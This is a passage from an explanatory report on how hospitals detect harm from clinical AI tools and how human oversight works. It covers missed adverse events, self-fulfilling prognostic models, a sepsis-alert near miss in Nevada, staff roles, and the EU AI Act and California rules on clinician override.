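Staff who approved a wrong recommendation, or wrongly took the lack of an alert as reassurance, may still discover the error when the patient gets worse. But a patient's decline leads staff to suspect the system only if the harm is visible and looks different from what the illness would have caused anyway. Staff also have to see enough cases to notice a pattern, and learn from the cases they see. On hospital wards, each of these conditions is often not met.

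### Harm that staff don't count as harm

*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examines how much patient harm hospitals detect. The inspectors asked hospitals whether their reporting and surveillance systems contained injuries that an earlier federal review had found among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered about 266 events. They had no record of 49% of the events, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether they had recorded another 16%.

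The 49% of harm events that hospitals missed overstates how much harm goes unseen, because a nurse may notice an injury that never reaches a reporting system. Hospitals said that in 46% of the missed events, or about 60 of the 266 harm events overall, staff had not considered what happened to be harm. Injuries are also common enough that another may not surprise staff. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports the inspectors' earlier finding that a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm during their stays.

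These figures cover harm of every kind. Harm may be even harder to notice when it results from an AI system failing to raise an alert. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, argues that existing safety reporting can't detect such harm at all, because a missing alert leaves no logged output and the hospital records the missed diagnosis as a clinician's omission. This claim is too strong for hospitals that log every run of a model, as the researchers in Bern did, because their logs contain the misleadingly low scores, though someone still has to think to check them.

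### Harm that looks like the illness

Drugs provide the closest evidence on whether staff can distinguish harm caused by treatment from illness. Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues (2012), in *Recognition of adverse drug events in older hospitalized medical patients*, studied 250 patients aged 65 or over on internal medicine wards at three Dutch hospitals. After each patient left, two experts searched the records for harm from drug treatment, including harm from not prescribing a drug the patient needed. They found 269 cases, of which the ward teams had missed 54 (20%).

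| How the harm appeared | Cases | Missed by the ward team |
|---|---|---|
| As a new problem | 183 | 9 (5%) |
| As an existing problem that persisted, worsened or was slow to improve | 86 | 45 (52%) |

When a drug made an existing problem worse or slowed recovery, the teams missed the connection about half the time. They also missed 30% of the harm from medication errors, compared with 10% of the harm from drugs that doctors had used properly. AI-caused deterioration always begins with an error, so 30% is the better comparison. Even among the 127 cases that were severe or worse, the teams missed 21.

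How often the teams recognised harm depended heavily on its type. They recognised all 23 cases of bleeding and 14 of 15 blood sugar disturbances, but only nine of 17 cases of worsening kidney function. Bleeding in a patient on a blood thinner immediately suggests the drug as the cause, while failing kidneys in a sick 80-year-old have many possible explanations.

By this evidence, the team in the insulin case, which blamed the woman's poor appetite, did worse than most real teams would. But a team could correctly conclude that the insulin dose was too high and still blame the doctor who signed the order rather than the tool. Staff therefore probably miss a dosing tool's role more often than they miss the drug's. However, Klopotowska and colleagues relied on written records, so a doctor who suspected a drug but didn't write it down or act on it would count as having missed it.

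Emergency doctors also often fail to recognise drug problems. *The effect of emergency department pharmacists on drug overuse and drug underuse* reports that they identified the cause in 59% of admissions that resulted from such problems, but missed it in 18 of 21 cases when the patient had come in after a fall. Sleeping pills and blood pressure drugs were among the usual causes, but a fall has so many ordinary explanations that doctors may not look further.

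Even the people responsible for safety are often unsure whether they have seen an AI error. ECRI (2026), an American patient safety organisation, surveyed 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% didn't know. Nine percent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

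### Too few cases for any one doctor

Suppose a faulty system raises the share of patients who deteriorate from 8% to 12%. A doctor who looks after 50 of these patients could miss even this large an increase, because on average six of them would deteriorate instead of four.

| | One doctor, 50 patients | Forty doctors, 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases without the fault (8%) | 4 | 160 |
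| Expected cases with the fault (12%) | 6 | 240 |
| Chance of at least the higher number without any fault | About 1 in 5 | Less than 1 in a billion |

Even when nothing is wrong, doctors see six or more cases about one time in five, so it would be unreasonable for them to blame the software each time. When the system is failing, a doctor still has a slightly more than one in four chance of seeing four cases or fewer, which is no more than usual.

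Across 2,000 patients, 80 extra cases are far more than chance would explain. But those patients are spread among 40 doctors, so each sees about two extra cases and can't tell which two they are. A doctor working alone would need about 320 patients to have a four in five chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. The doctor would also have to know the old rate exactly and keep count, which few do. Pooling the cases solves most of this problem, as discussed in a later section.

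When a device's output is a probability, it is even harder to judge from individual patients. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, because one in five patients given that probability should be healthy. The fault would become clear only across many patients, for example if the device gave 80% to each of 100 patients and just 30 had the disease, and a report about any one of them would not reveal it.

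Doctors could pool their experience by reporting odd cases, but they may prefer to tell the people nearby. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a Swiss survey about electronic records, found that physicians preferred informing colleagues and supervisors to contacting the hospital's IT department or filing formal incident reports. Cases mentioned only in conversation are not counted together, so a hospital may not notice that many doctors have seen them.

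### Two experiments on learning from outcomes

A doctor who sees enough cases and learns each outcome straight away might be expected to find out that a system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) with doctors recruited through an online survey platform. The doctors had to imagine treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug of unproven effectiveness.

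In the first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience each saw 60 fictitious patients. On-screen labels, supposedly from an AI system, described 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

The labels were false. In both groups, 70% of patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between 70 and 20.

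The second experiment, with 118 different physicians, used the same procedure but a useless drug. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| Experiment | AI label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (drug works) | High sensitivity | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First (drug works) | Low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51 | 50 |
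| Second (drug useless) | High sensitivity | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second (drug useless) | Low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians judged almost perfectly how well the drug worked in the low-sensitivity group, but thought it worked better in the other group and kept treating that group more. As a result, the low-sensitivity group had about five fewer recoveries per physician. In the second experiment, the physicians believed that the labels were right and that a useless drug worked.

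The physicians changed the evidence they saw by following the labels. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 high-sensitivity patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 65% of the first group would recover and 48% of the second. Anyone who compared only these totals would conclude that the labels were accurate, although the whole gap arose because the physician treated more of the first group. To discover this, the physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. Following the labels also left only about three high-sensitivity patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug.

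That explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, because about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group however the physician treated them. The groups differed in how many patients took the drug and then recovered, about 16 in the high-sensitivity group and eight in the low-sensitivity group. Such cases make a treatment seem to work. Some of the same researchers had found this earlier with an invented medicine that did nothing. The more often people used it, the more likely they were to believe in it (Blanco, Barberia and Matute, *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, 2014). The physicians also had good evidence against the drug, because about 19 patients in the low-sensitivity group went without it and 13 of them recovered anyway.

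The high-sensitivity group's ratings, 69.5 and 67.6, are both close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered and paid little attention to the untreated ones. Scepticism about AI offered no clear protection, since in the first experiment neither physicians' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was had a significant effect on whom they treated.

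The task was very artificial, and Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. The physicians had no medical history and no knowledge of the disease, so it was sensible to follow the label at first, but the ratings they gave after 60 outcomes are harder to defend. The experiments also had no comparison group that saw the same labels from a human expert, so they can't show that AI labels mislead doctors more than other labels do. An earlier version with members of the public, which did not describe the labels as coming from AI, gave much the same result.

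On a real ward, doctors know far more about each patient, which should help them doubt a wrong label. But they get much slower feedback, and no one sees 60 patients in a row with the same disease and the same two options.

### Forecasts that make themselves come true

In the first experiment, the labels looked right partly because physicians acted on them. A model's forecast of death can look right for the same reason. In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman is in intensive care with severe pneumonia. Someone has filed another patient's scan report in her record, so the hospital's survival model treats her as having advanced cancer and estimates her chance of survival at 5%. Without that report, the estimate would have been 45%. Her doctors and family want to spare her a pointless ordeal, so they decide against a ventilator, and she dies two days later.

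The death fits the forecast, so nobody has a reason to check the record. If the team had continued treatment and she had recovered, they might have asked how the model could be so wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* makes this point about patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Withdrawing life support can be a highly reasonable decision, but if the prognosis was mistaken, doctors cannot learn from the mistake.

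Reviewing more cases would only make the model look more accurate. Suppose it wrongly predicts a 5% chance of survival for each of 100 patients, 45 of whom would survive with full treatment. Doctors limit treatment for all of them, and five survive. A reviewer would find that the survival rate matched the prediction exactly, and this match would hide 40 avoidable deaths.

People can move towards a prediction without coming to trust it more. One experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) had 201 people make the same kind of choice five times and told them after each round what an AI system had predicted. The system never updated its predictions, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, while participants' belief in its accuracy stayed at about 58%. The task was simple and unrelated to medicine, and doctors usually have stronger reasons for or against following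 a forecast.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem formally. Its example is a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease and wants to spare some patients the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and it stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the worst outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients it helps. The table adds invented figures for 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. The ranking works as it did for the sepsis models, with survival as the outcome and ties counting as half.

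| Who receives radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model gets better at distinguishing patients who survive from those who die. A hospital that monitored only how well the model distinguishes the two groups would think the change had gone well.

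The general proof uses a simplified hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, and a model that divides patients by a single yes-or-no feature. A model is harmful if one group does worse than before, and self-fulfilling if it ranks patients at least as well as before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the ranking can't get worse if the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of survival and the hospital now gives it only to patients with good forecasts. Some patients may have lost a treatment that helped them if the hospital used to treat everyone, or gained one if it used to treat no one. The ranking can improve in either case, so the hospital can't use it to tell whether patients benefited unless it also knows what its doctors did before.

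Deterioration alerts usually have the opposite effect, because patients with bad forecasts get more treatment. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient stays well, the alert will look false. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review, describes the same effect in models that predict readmission, where a high-risk forecast prompts care that prevents the readmission. A hospital that judges its models by accuracy alone could therefore keep a harmful one and withdraw a helpful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the poor results of Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan, but it could do so only if staff there were acting on the alerts in time to prevent sepsis.

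A hospital can also check a model's calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. This check would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example, since only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survived. It would not have helped in the pneumonia example, where the forecasts were wrong at first and became accurate when doctors acted on them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed any group's outcomes, so steady calibration is not evidence that a model is helping.

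Real hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one, and real models use many features, so the proof shows that the problem can occur but not how often. In simulations, harmful models kept or improved their ranking even with ordinary-sized treatment effects, and the ranking sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

The evidence from real patients concerns doctors' forecasts. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, reviewed 1,431 people who had been in a coma after a cardiac arrest and died at one American centre. Most died after doctors withdrew life support because the outlook for the brain seemed poor. For each patient, a few of the 38 participating experts estimated the chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. At least one expert put it at 1% or more in 913 cases (64%). That is a low threshold, and at least one expert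 put the chance at 10% or more in only 203 cases (14%). A model trained on these records would still class all 1,431 as patients who could not be saved.

How long doctors wait before withdrawing support seems to matter. Doctors who withdrew it because of a poor neurological outlook did so a median of 76 hours after the cardiac arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake. At another hospital, doctors usually observed patients for at least seven days. According to *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*, some patients there continued treatment despite poor signs and left hospital still unconscious, and none made an unexpected late recovery. Self-fulfilling forecasts were therefore probably rare at that hospital, but its results can't show what happens where doctors decide within three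 days.

### When outcomes do expose a fault

Staff are much more likely to look for another cause when a patient's illness doesn't explain the harm well. Sinus disease doesn't puncture the base of the skull, so injuries during sinus surgery drew attention to the TruDi navigation device. One of the lawsuits in Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) alleges that the product was arguably safer before the company added AI. Whether the AI was at fault remains unsettled, even though the injuries were so striking.

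Cases that occur close together can also reveal a fault. Suppose a ward normally has one severe case of low blood sugar a month. Three in one night would occur by chance about once in 450 years, so staff would look for a shared cause by morning. The same three cases over three months would look normal. Staff may therefore discover within a day that a dosing tool is recommending ten times too much insulin, while a tool that recommends slightly too much for everyone could go unnoticed for months and injure more people.

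An outcome can also contradict what the system reported. Babic and colleagues describe a patient in 2019 whose HeartFlow test, a software analysis of the heart's arteries, came back negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a scan showed that the earlier result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a procedure to examine the arteries. The error came to light because the negative result had made such pain unlikely. The company then investigated and blamed one of its analysts, not the software.

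Sometimes the evidence that contradicts the system comes from outside the patient's care. A hospital in Tennessee used AI software called Sentri7 to detect missing drugs. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* reports that a nurse stole leftover fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, for months without the software raising an alarm. According to state records, the software should have flagged the discrepancies, although one specialist suspects the hospital was using it incorrectly. The theft was discovered because colleagues saw the nurse slurring his words and struggling to stay awake at work.

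## What clinical oversight requires of staff and hospitals

Hospitals and developers often respond to concerns about AI errors by saying that a clinician makes the final decision. A spokesperson for Kaiser Permanente, a California hospital group, says this in World Journal's Chinese-language news report *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*. In the insulin case, a doctor did have the final decision over the dosing tool and approved the order, but the patient still ended up in intensive care.

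To prevent harm, a clinician must see the AI system's output in time and keep the skill to judge it. They also need information that doesn't come from the system, time to check the output, and the authority to reject it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

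If each of the five conditions held for 90% of recommendations, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59%. But the conditions probably tend to fail together. On a short-staffed night, for example, staff have less time to check a recommendation and fewer senior colleagues to support them if they refuse it. All five conditions would then hold for more than 59% of recommendations, but the failures would be concentrated on nights like these.

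Few studies measure whether oversight protects patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, most of which measured short-term task performance. Only four of the 26 studies on treatment decisions measured success by patients' clinical outcomes.

### The dialysis near miss in Nevada

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described a near miss to Scientific American. A few years earlier, he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. As he listened to the crew's report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, followed the hospital's protocol and told him to take her to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

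When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys couldn't cope with a large infusion and that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician overheard the argument and instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The charge nurse knew about the alert and the protocol and, once Hart objected, about the woman's kidneys. Hart had examined her and could refuse to give the fluid, but he couldn't prescribe anything else. If nobody had intervened, his refusal would have left her dangerously low blood pressure untreated. The physician could change the treatment but learned of the dispute only by overhearing it, and on a ward at night there might have been no physician nearby.

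The alert may have been right, because low blood pressure can be a sign of sepsis. If so, the problem was a protocol that prescribed the same treatment for every alert, and harm from the fluid would not count as AI-caused deterioration. Some dialysis patients with sepsis need fluid, so the charge nurse's instruction had some basis.

This is Hart's account, and the magazine quotes neither the charge nurse nor the physician. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case and that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) relies on the same article, so it doesn't confirm the story independently. The case is good evidence of how an alert can become an order, but not of how often this happens.

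### Seeing the output in time, with something to check it against

Hart saw the alert before treatment began, but staff watching an automated ventilator see a new setting only after the machine has applied it. Even an instant alert can come too late if the system measures the wrong thing. In 2023 UC Davis Health gave patients on its bone marrow transplant unit a chest sensor called BioButton, which tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. According to Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, managers said it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding. Beebe objected that those measurements change late in such a stroke, after signs the sensor couldn't detect, such as slurred speech.

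UC Davis stopped using the device after about a year. Beebe says nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems much faster than the sensor did. The hospital says the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring, which it had kept running during the pilot.

Not all oversight has to be immediate. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from systemic oversight, in which people look for problems across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. A ventilator that adjusts itself continually could not work if someone had to approve each change. Systemic oversight can protect later patients, but it usually comes too late for a patient already receiving the wrong treatment.

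The catheter gave Hart information that didn't come from the alert. The doctor in the insulin case would have had to look beyond the medication list, because the tool had used the same outdated list. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues argue in *Beyond Automation* (2026) that meaningful oversight requires competence and independent judgement, not just a person's presence. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test the claim.

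Clinicians don't need to know the answer beforehand to check software's output, as long as they have independent information to check it against. This matters because software can be most useful when it finds something they don't know. At Stanford, a physician reported that ChatEHR, a tool for answering questions about a patient's record, had found crucial information buried in a cancer patient's file, which helped a team that included six pathologists reach a diagnosis. The team could check that information by reading the original entry.

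### Time to check and authority to refuse

Elven Mitchell, the Kaiser intensive care nurse who receives alerts from a central monitoring team, estimates that about half of them are false. Checking every alert takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and monitors them continuously.

AI could also free up time for checking. Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, uses an AI agent called Sofiya to phone patients before a heart procedure. The unit's director says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about 80 minutes a day. A Mount Sinai nurse told the city council that nurses must still check Sofiya's work. The time saved helps with oversight only if it exceeds the time nurses spend on those checks and the hospital doesn't use it to cut staff.

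Staff authority to overrule software is harder to measure. Senator Ed Markey told a Senate hearing that some nurses cannot override clinical decision software without permission, MeriTalk reports. Markey was promoting a bill on the subject, and his remark doesn't show how many hospitals have such rules.

There is also a good argument against making refusal too easy. Early treatment matters in sepsis, and a protocol spares staff from debating each case while the patient gets worse. Clinicians often reject correct advice, as they did in the lung pathology trial and the intensive care simulation, so some patients would suffer if any member of staff could set a protocol aside. In Hart's case, refusal was safe because someone who could order another treatment decided quickly. A hospital that grants a right to refuse also needs to make such a person available.

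### Who sees the patient and who can override

Different members of staff meet different conditions. The table shows a common division of work, though local rules vary.

| Role | Sees the patient | Sees the AI output | Power to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Throughout the shift | Alerts and risk displays | Can question or refuse an order, but usually can't replace it |
| Ward doctor | Briefly, and at night often only when called | Recommendations awaiting approval, and some alerts | Can change the treatment |
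| Pharmacist | Seldom | Drug orders, and AI suggestions sent for review | Can query or hold an order, and in some hospitals correct it |
| Remote monitoring staff | By camera or not at all | Alerts for many patients | Can pass on an alert or sometimes dismiss it, but can't treat |

The nurse usually knows most about how the patient looks but has little power over the treatment. The doctor can change it but may be approving it from another ward. A pharmacist is well placed to notice a wrong dose or an outdated kidney test, but is unlikely to hear a patient mumbling at night. Remote staff may spot a trend that a busy nurse has missed, but they depend on the nurse to find out whether it is real.

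Oversight can therefore fail even when all staff do their own jobs well. In the insulin case, the nurse who heard the woman mumbling hadn't seen how the tool calculated the dose, and the doctor who approved the dose wasn't there to hear her. One of them would have had to call the other to connect the mumbling with the dose.

Wells and Park use a fictional nurse, Susan, to describe how this division can feel. Susan receives an instruction from a virtual nurse whose name and location she never learns, and she can't find anyone with the power to override the AI system that schedules her shifts. In their November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, Wells and Park argue that hospitals are introducing AI hastily, haphazardly and seemingly covertly. They call AI a marketing term and argue that technical benchmarks are not enough to judge a tool,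 because AI also changes who has power at work.

Wells and Park drew on focus groups with nurses, a workshop, and industry and news sources. These methods are good for finding problems that a hospital's own figures would miss, but not for measuring how common those problems are. Wells and Park say hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. Their sources for this claim are a nurses' union survey and the Scientific American article in which Hart's story appears, so their report and that article are not independent evidence for it.

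National Nurses United, a nurses' union, campaigns against much of the AI that hospitals use. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that many nurses in the union's survey disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and shift handover notes. Nurses who disagree with the software need a way to act on their concerns, even though their disagreement doesn't establish that the software was wrong.

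Supporters of hospital AI argue that no human could continuously track a patient's full record, test results and monitors. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found its sepsis model improved outcomes. Some hospitals give nurses a larger role than Susan has. At Mount Sinai, a wound-care nurse proposed a tool that predicts bedsores and now trains colleagues to use it, and the hospital reports high uptake. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, says he staffed his team with doctors until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises asking nurses first, and believing the nurse if a doctor disagrees.

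These examples weaken the claim that hospitals simply impose AI on nurses, but they don't show that a nurse at either hospital could stop a wrong order at night.

### Whether staff keep the skill to judge

Clinicians who use AI for years might lose the ability to work without it. The main measurement of this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, while AI software marks suspicious areas on the screen. Sánchez reports a study of colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

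The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some or all of the drop. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, the software raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that always uses the software might accept some loss of unaided skill in return for that gain. The loss would matter when the software was unavailable or missed an adenoma that the doctor would once have spotted. Oversight depends on doctors catching the software's mistakes, but neither study, as Sánchez reports them, measured how often they did.

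In intensive care, loss of skill from automation is still inferred rather than directly observed. Suppose a nurse used to adjust a ventilator's oxygen ten times a shift, and an automated mode cuts this to once, leaving the nurse with a tenth of the practice. If a faulty sensor forces the nurse to take over, the patient may already be unstable, and the nurse won't have followed how the patient responded to each change. Gaube and colleagues note that a safe handover from an AI system requires the person to know enough about the current situation. A nurse whose skills are intact could still lack that knowledge on a particular night.

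None of the nine main studies Sánchez appraises measured whether intensive care staff became less able to step in as automation increased. The research reviewed by Strong and colleagues mostly uses short-term measures, which would not reveal a skill fading over several years. Automation could also help, because a nurse who spends less time adjusting the machine can spend more time watching the patient. New staff may be at greater risk than experienced staff because they might never learn to do the task by hand, but this is also an inference.

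### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the companies that make high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Under *Article 14*, which the European Commission has published online, makers must build systems that people can oversee effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The maker must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

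The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the rules for hospitals. A hospital must assign oversight of the AI system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the AI Act, it must suspend its use and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

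The two articles cover authority and competence well, but they set no minimum time for checking and don't expressly require a source of information independent of the system. The term "support" could include having enough staff, though the Act leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources. The duty on automation bias may achieve little, since even physicians trained in AI literacy have followed wrong advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper, argues that the Act focuses too much on makers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

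Hart's case shows how a hospital could meet the formal requirement and still have weak oversight. The hospital might name a trained physician as the overseer when only a nurse, who isn't an overseer, has seen the catheter. A stop button would not have helped either, because the alert had already started the protocol.

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the new dates.

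| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Staff AI literacy | In force since 2 February 2025, weakened on 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older systems | By 2 August 2030 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the August 2028 date applies to medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but this exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. A private hospital could therefore keep using a dosing device launched in 2027 without ever having to meet Article 26 for it.

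The amending law also lets the Commission limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for some devices if existing product law protects patients at least as well. Employers must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the earlier, stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

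Hospitals may need the extra time. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for their obligations. But because of the delay, patients depend for now on existing device law and whatever oversight each hospital chooses to organise.

### What US rules leave to hospitals

Ziad Obermeyer of Berkeley notes that, unlike drugs, AI in US healthcare has no single gatekeeper, and hospitals often have to validate tools themselves. Strong and colleagues note that the FDA has published guiding principles for machine-learning devices, one of which concerns how well the person and the AI perform together. The principles don't specify how many nurses a hospital needs to check alerts or who may refuse a protocol.

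California goes further with AB 1979, which from 1 January 2027 will require healthcare providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement when they use AI. It will also bar providers from letting AI independently do work that requires a licence. *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (KALW, September 2026) reported that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed the bill because its definition of AI could include tools that are already regulated and widely used. World Journal later reported that the state's hospital and medical associations were neutral on the law. The medical association had opposed the bill until its author narrowed the wording.

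AB 1979 might not have settled the dispute in Nevada, even if it had applied there. Both nurses were licensed professionals, and a duty to protect independent judgement doesn't determine whose judgement should prevail.

A second Californian bill, AB 2575, dealt more directly with refusal to follow AI. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, it would have prohibited employers from retaliating against workers who overrode the AI when they judged this appropriate for the patient. It would also have stopped a company or hospital from defending itself in court by arguing that a worker should have overridden the AI. The California State Assembly lists nurses and other labour groups among the bill's supporters, and associations of physicians, hospitals and health plans among its opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but praised its aims and urged legislators to return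 to the subject, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026).

In October 2025, Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the US Senate to protect professionals who override AI, and the bill went to committee. Without such a law, a nurse in Hart's position has to rely on general employment and licensing rules, the hospital's own policy and, in some places, a union contract. Beebe's contract at UC Davis let her request a formal discussion with managers before the sensors arrived. She says they had few clear answers about how quickly nurses should respond to the alerts.

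## How human review can be designed to catch errors sooner

The chance that an AI recommendation is wrong and gets past human review is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. If 5% of a dosing tool's recommendations are wrong and the doctor misses 20% of those, 1% of all recommendations are errors that get through. If the doctor misses 60% because the tool's figure has swayed them, 3% get through. At 200 recommendations a day, that is six wrong doses instead of two.

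This calculation includes errors that the reviewer would also have made alone, because the patient gets the wrong treatment either way. Hospitals can rarely change the model they buy, but they do control how reviewers work with it.

### When clinicians and software fail on the same cases

A doctor who gets 10% of cases wrong may miss far more than 10% of an AI system's errors, because cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that hospitals measure how often clinicians and a language model get the same cases wrong before they adopt the model. Clinicians and the model judge the same cases separately, and evaluators compare both sets of judgments with the correct answers.

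| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of all cases but in 20% of the cases the model gets wrong (15 of 75). If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about seven cases instead of 15.

The lung pathology trial is a real example of much greater overlap between human and AI errors. Working without AI, the pathologists were wrong in about 17% of all readings, but in 72% (86 of 120) of the readings where the AI was wrong. Those 120 readings came from only 15 cases, so the exact figure is uncertain.

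Doctors' errors may overlap less with those of language models. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which the models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. A doctor may therefore be a better check on a model than another model would be. But models also learn from text that doctors wrote, so they may reproduce doctors' bad habits.

The proposed audit would be hard to pass. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it and the clinicians are wrong together more than 1.2 times as often as chance predicts. They calculate that a model whose errors were unrelated to the clinicians' errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases, but a smaller audit could still reveal an overlap as large as the one in the lung trial. The proposal is conceptual,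 and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a comparison for a language model using the hospital's own cases.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the output

Reviewers also miss errors because the tool's recommendation influences their judgment. A hospital can reduce this influence by having the doctor enter a dose before seeing the recommendation, and asking for a reason if the two differ widely. In the insulin case, a doctor who had entered 18 units would have had to explain why he was approving 30. The method could still fail if the doctor relied on the same outdated medication list as the tool, since he might then enter 30 himself.

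In a simulation, intensive care doctors all wrote down a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation, and they stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The simulation had no comparison group that saw the recommendation straight away, so it can't show how much writing down a dose first helped.

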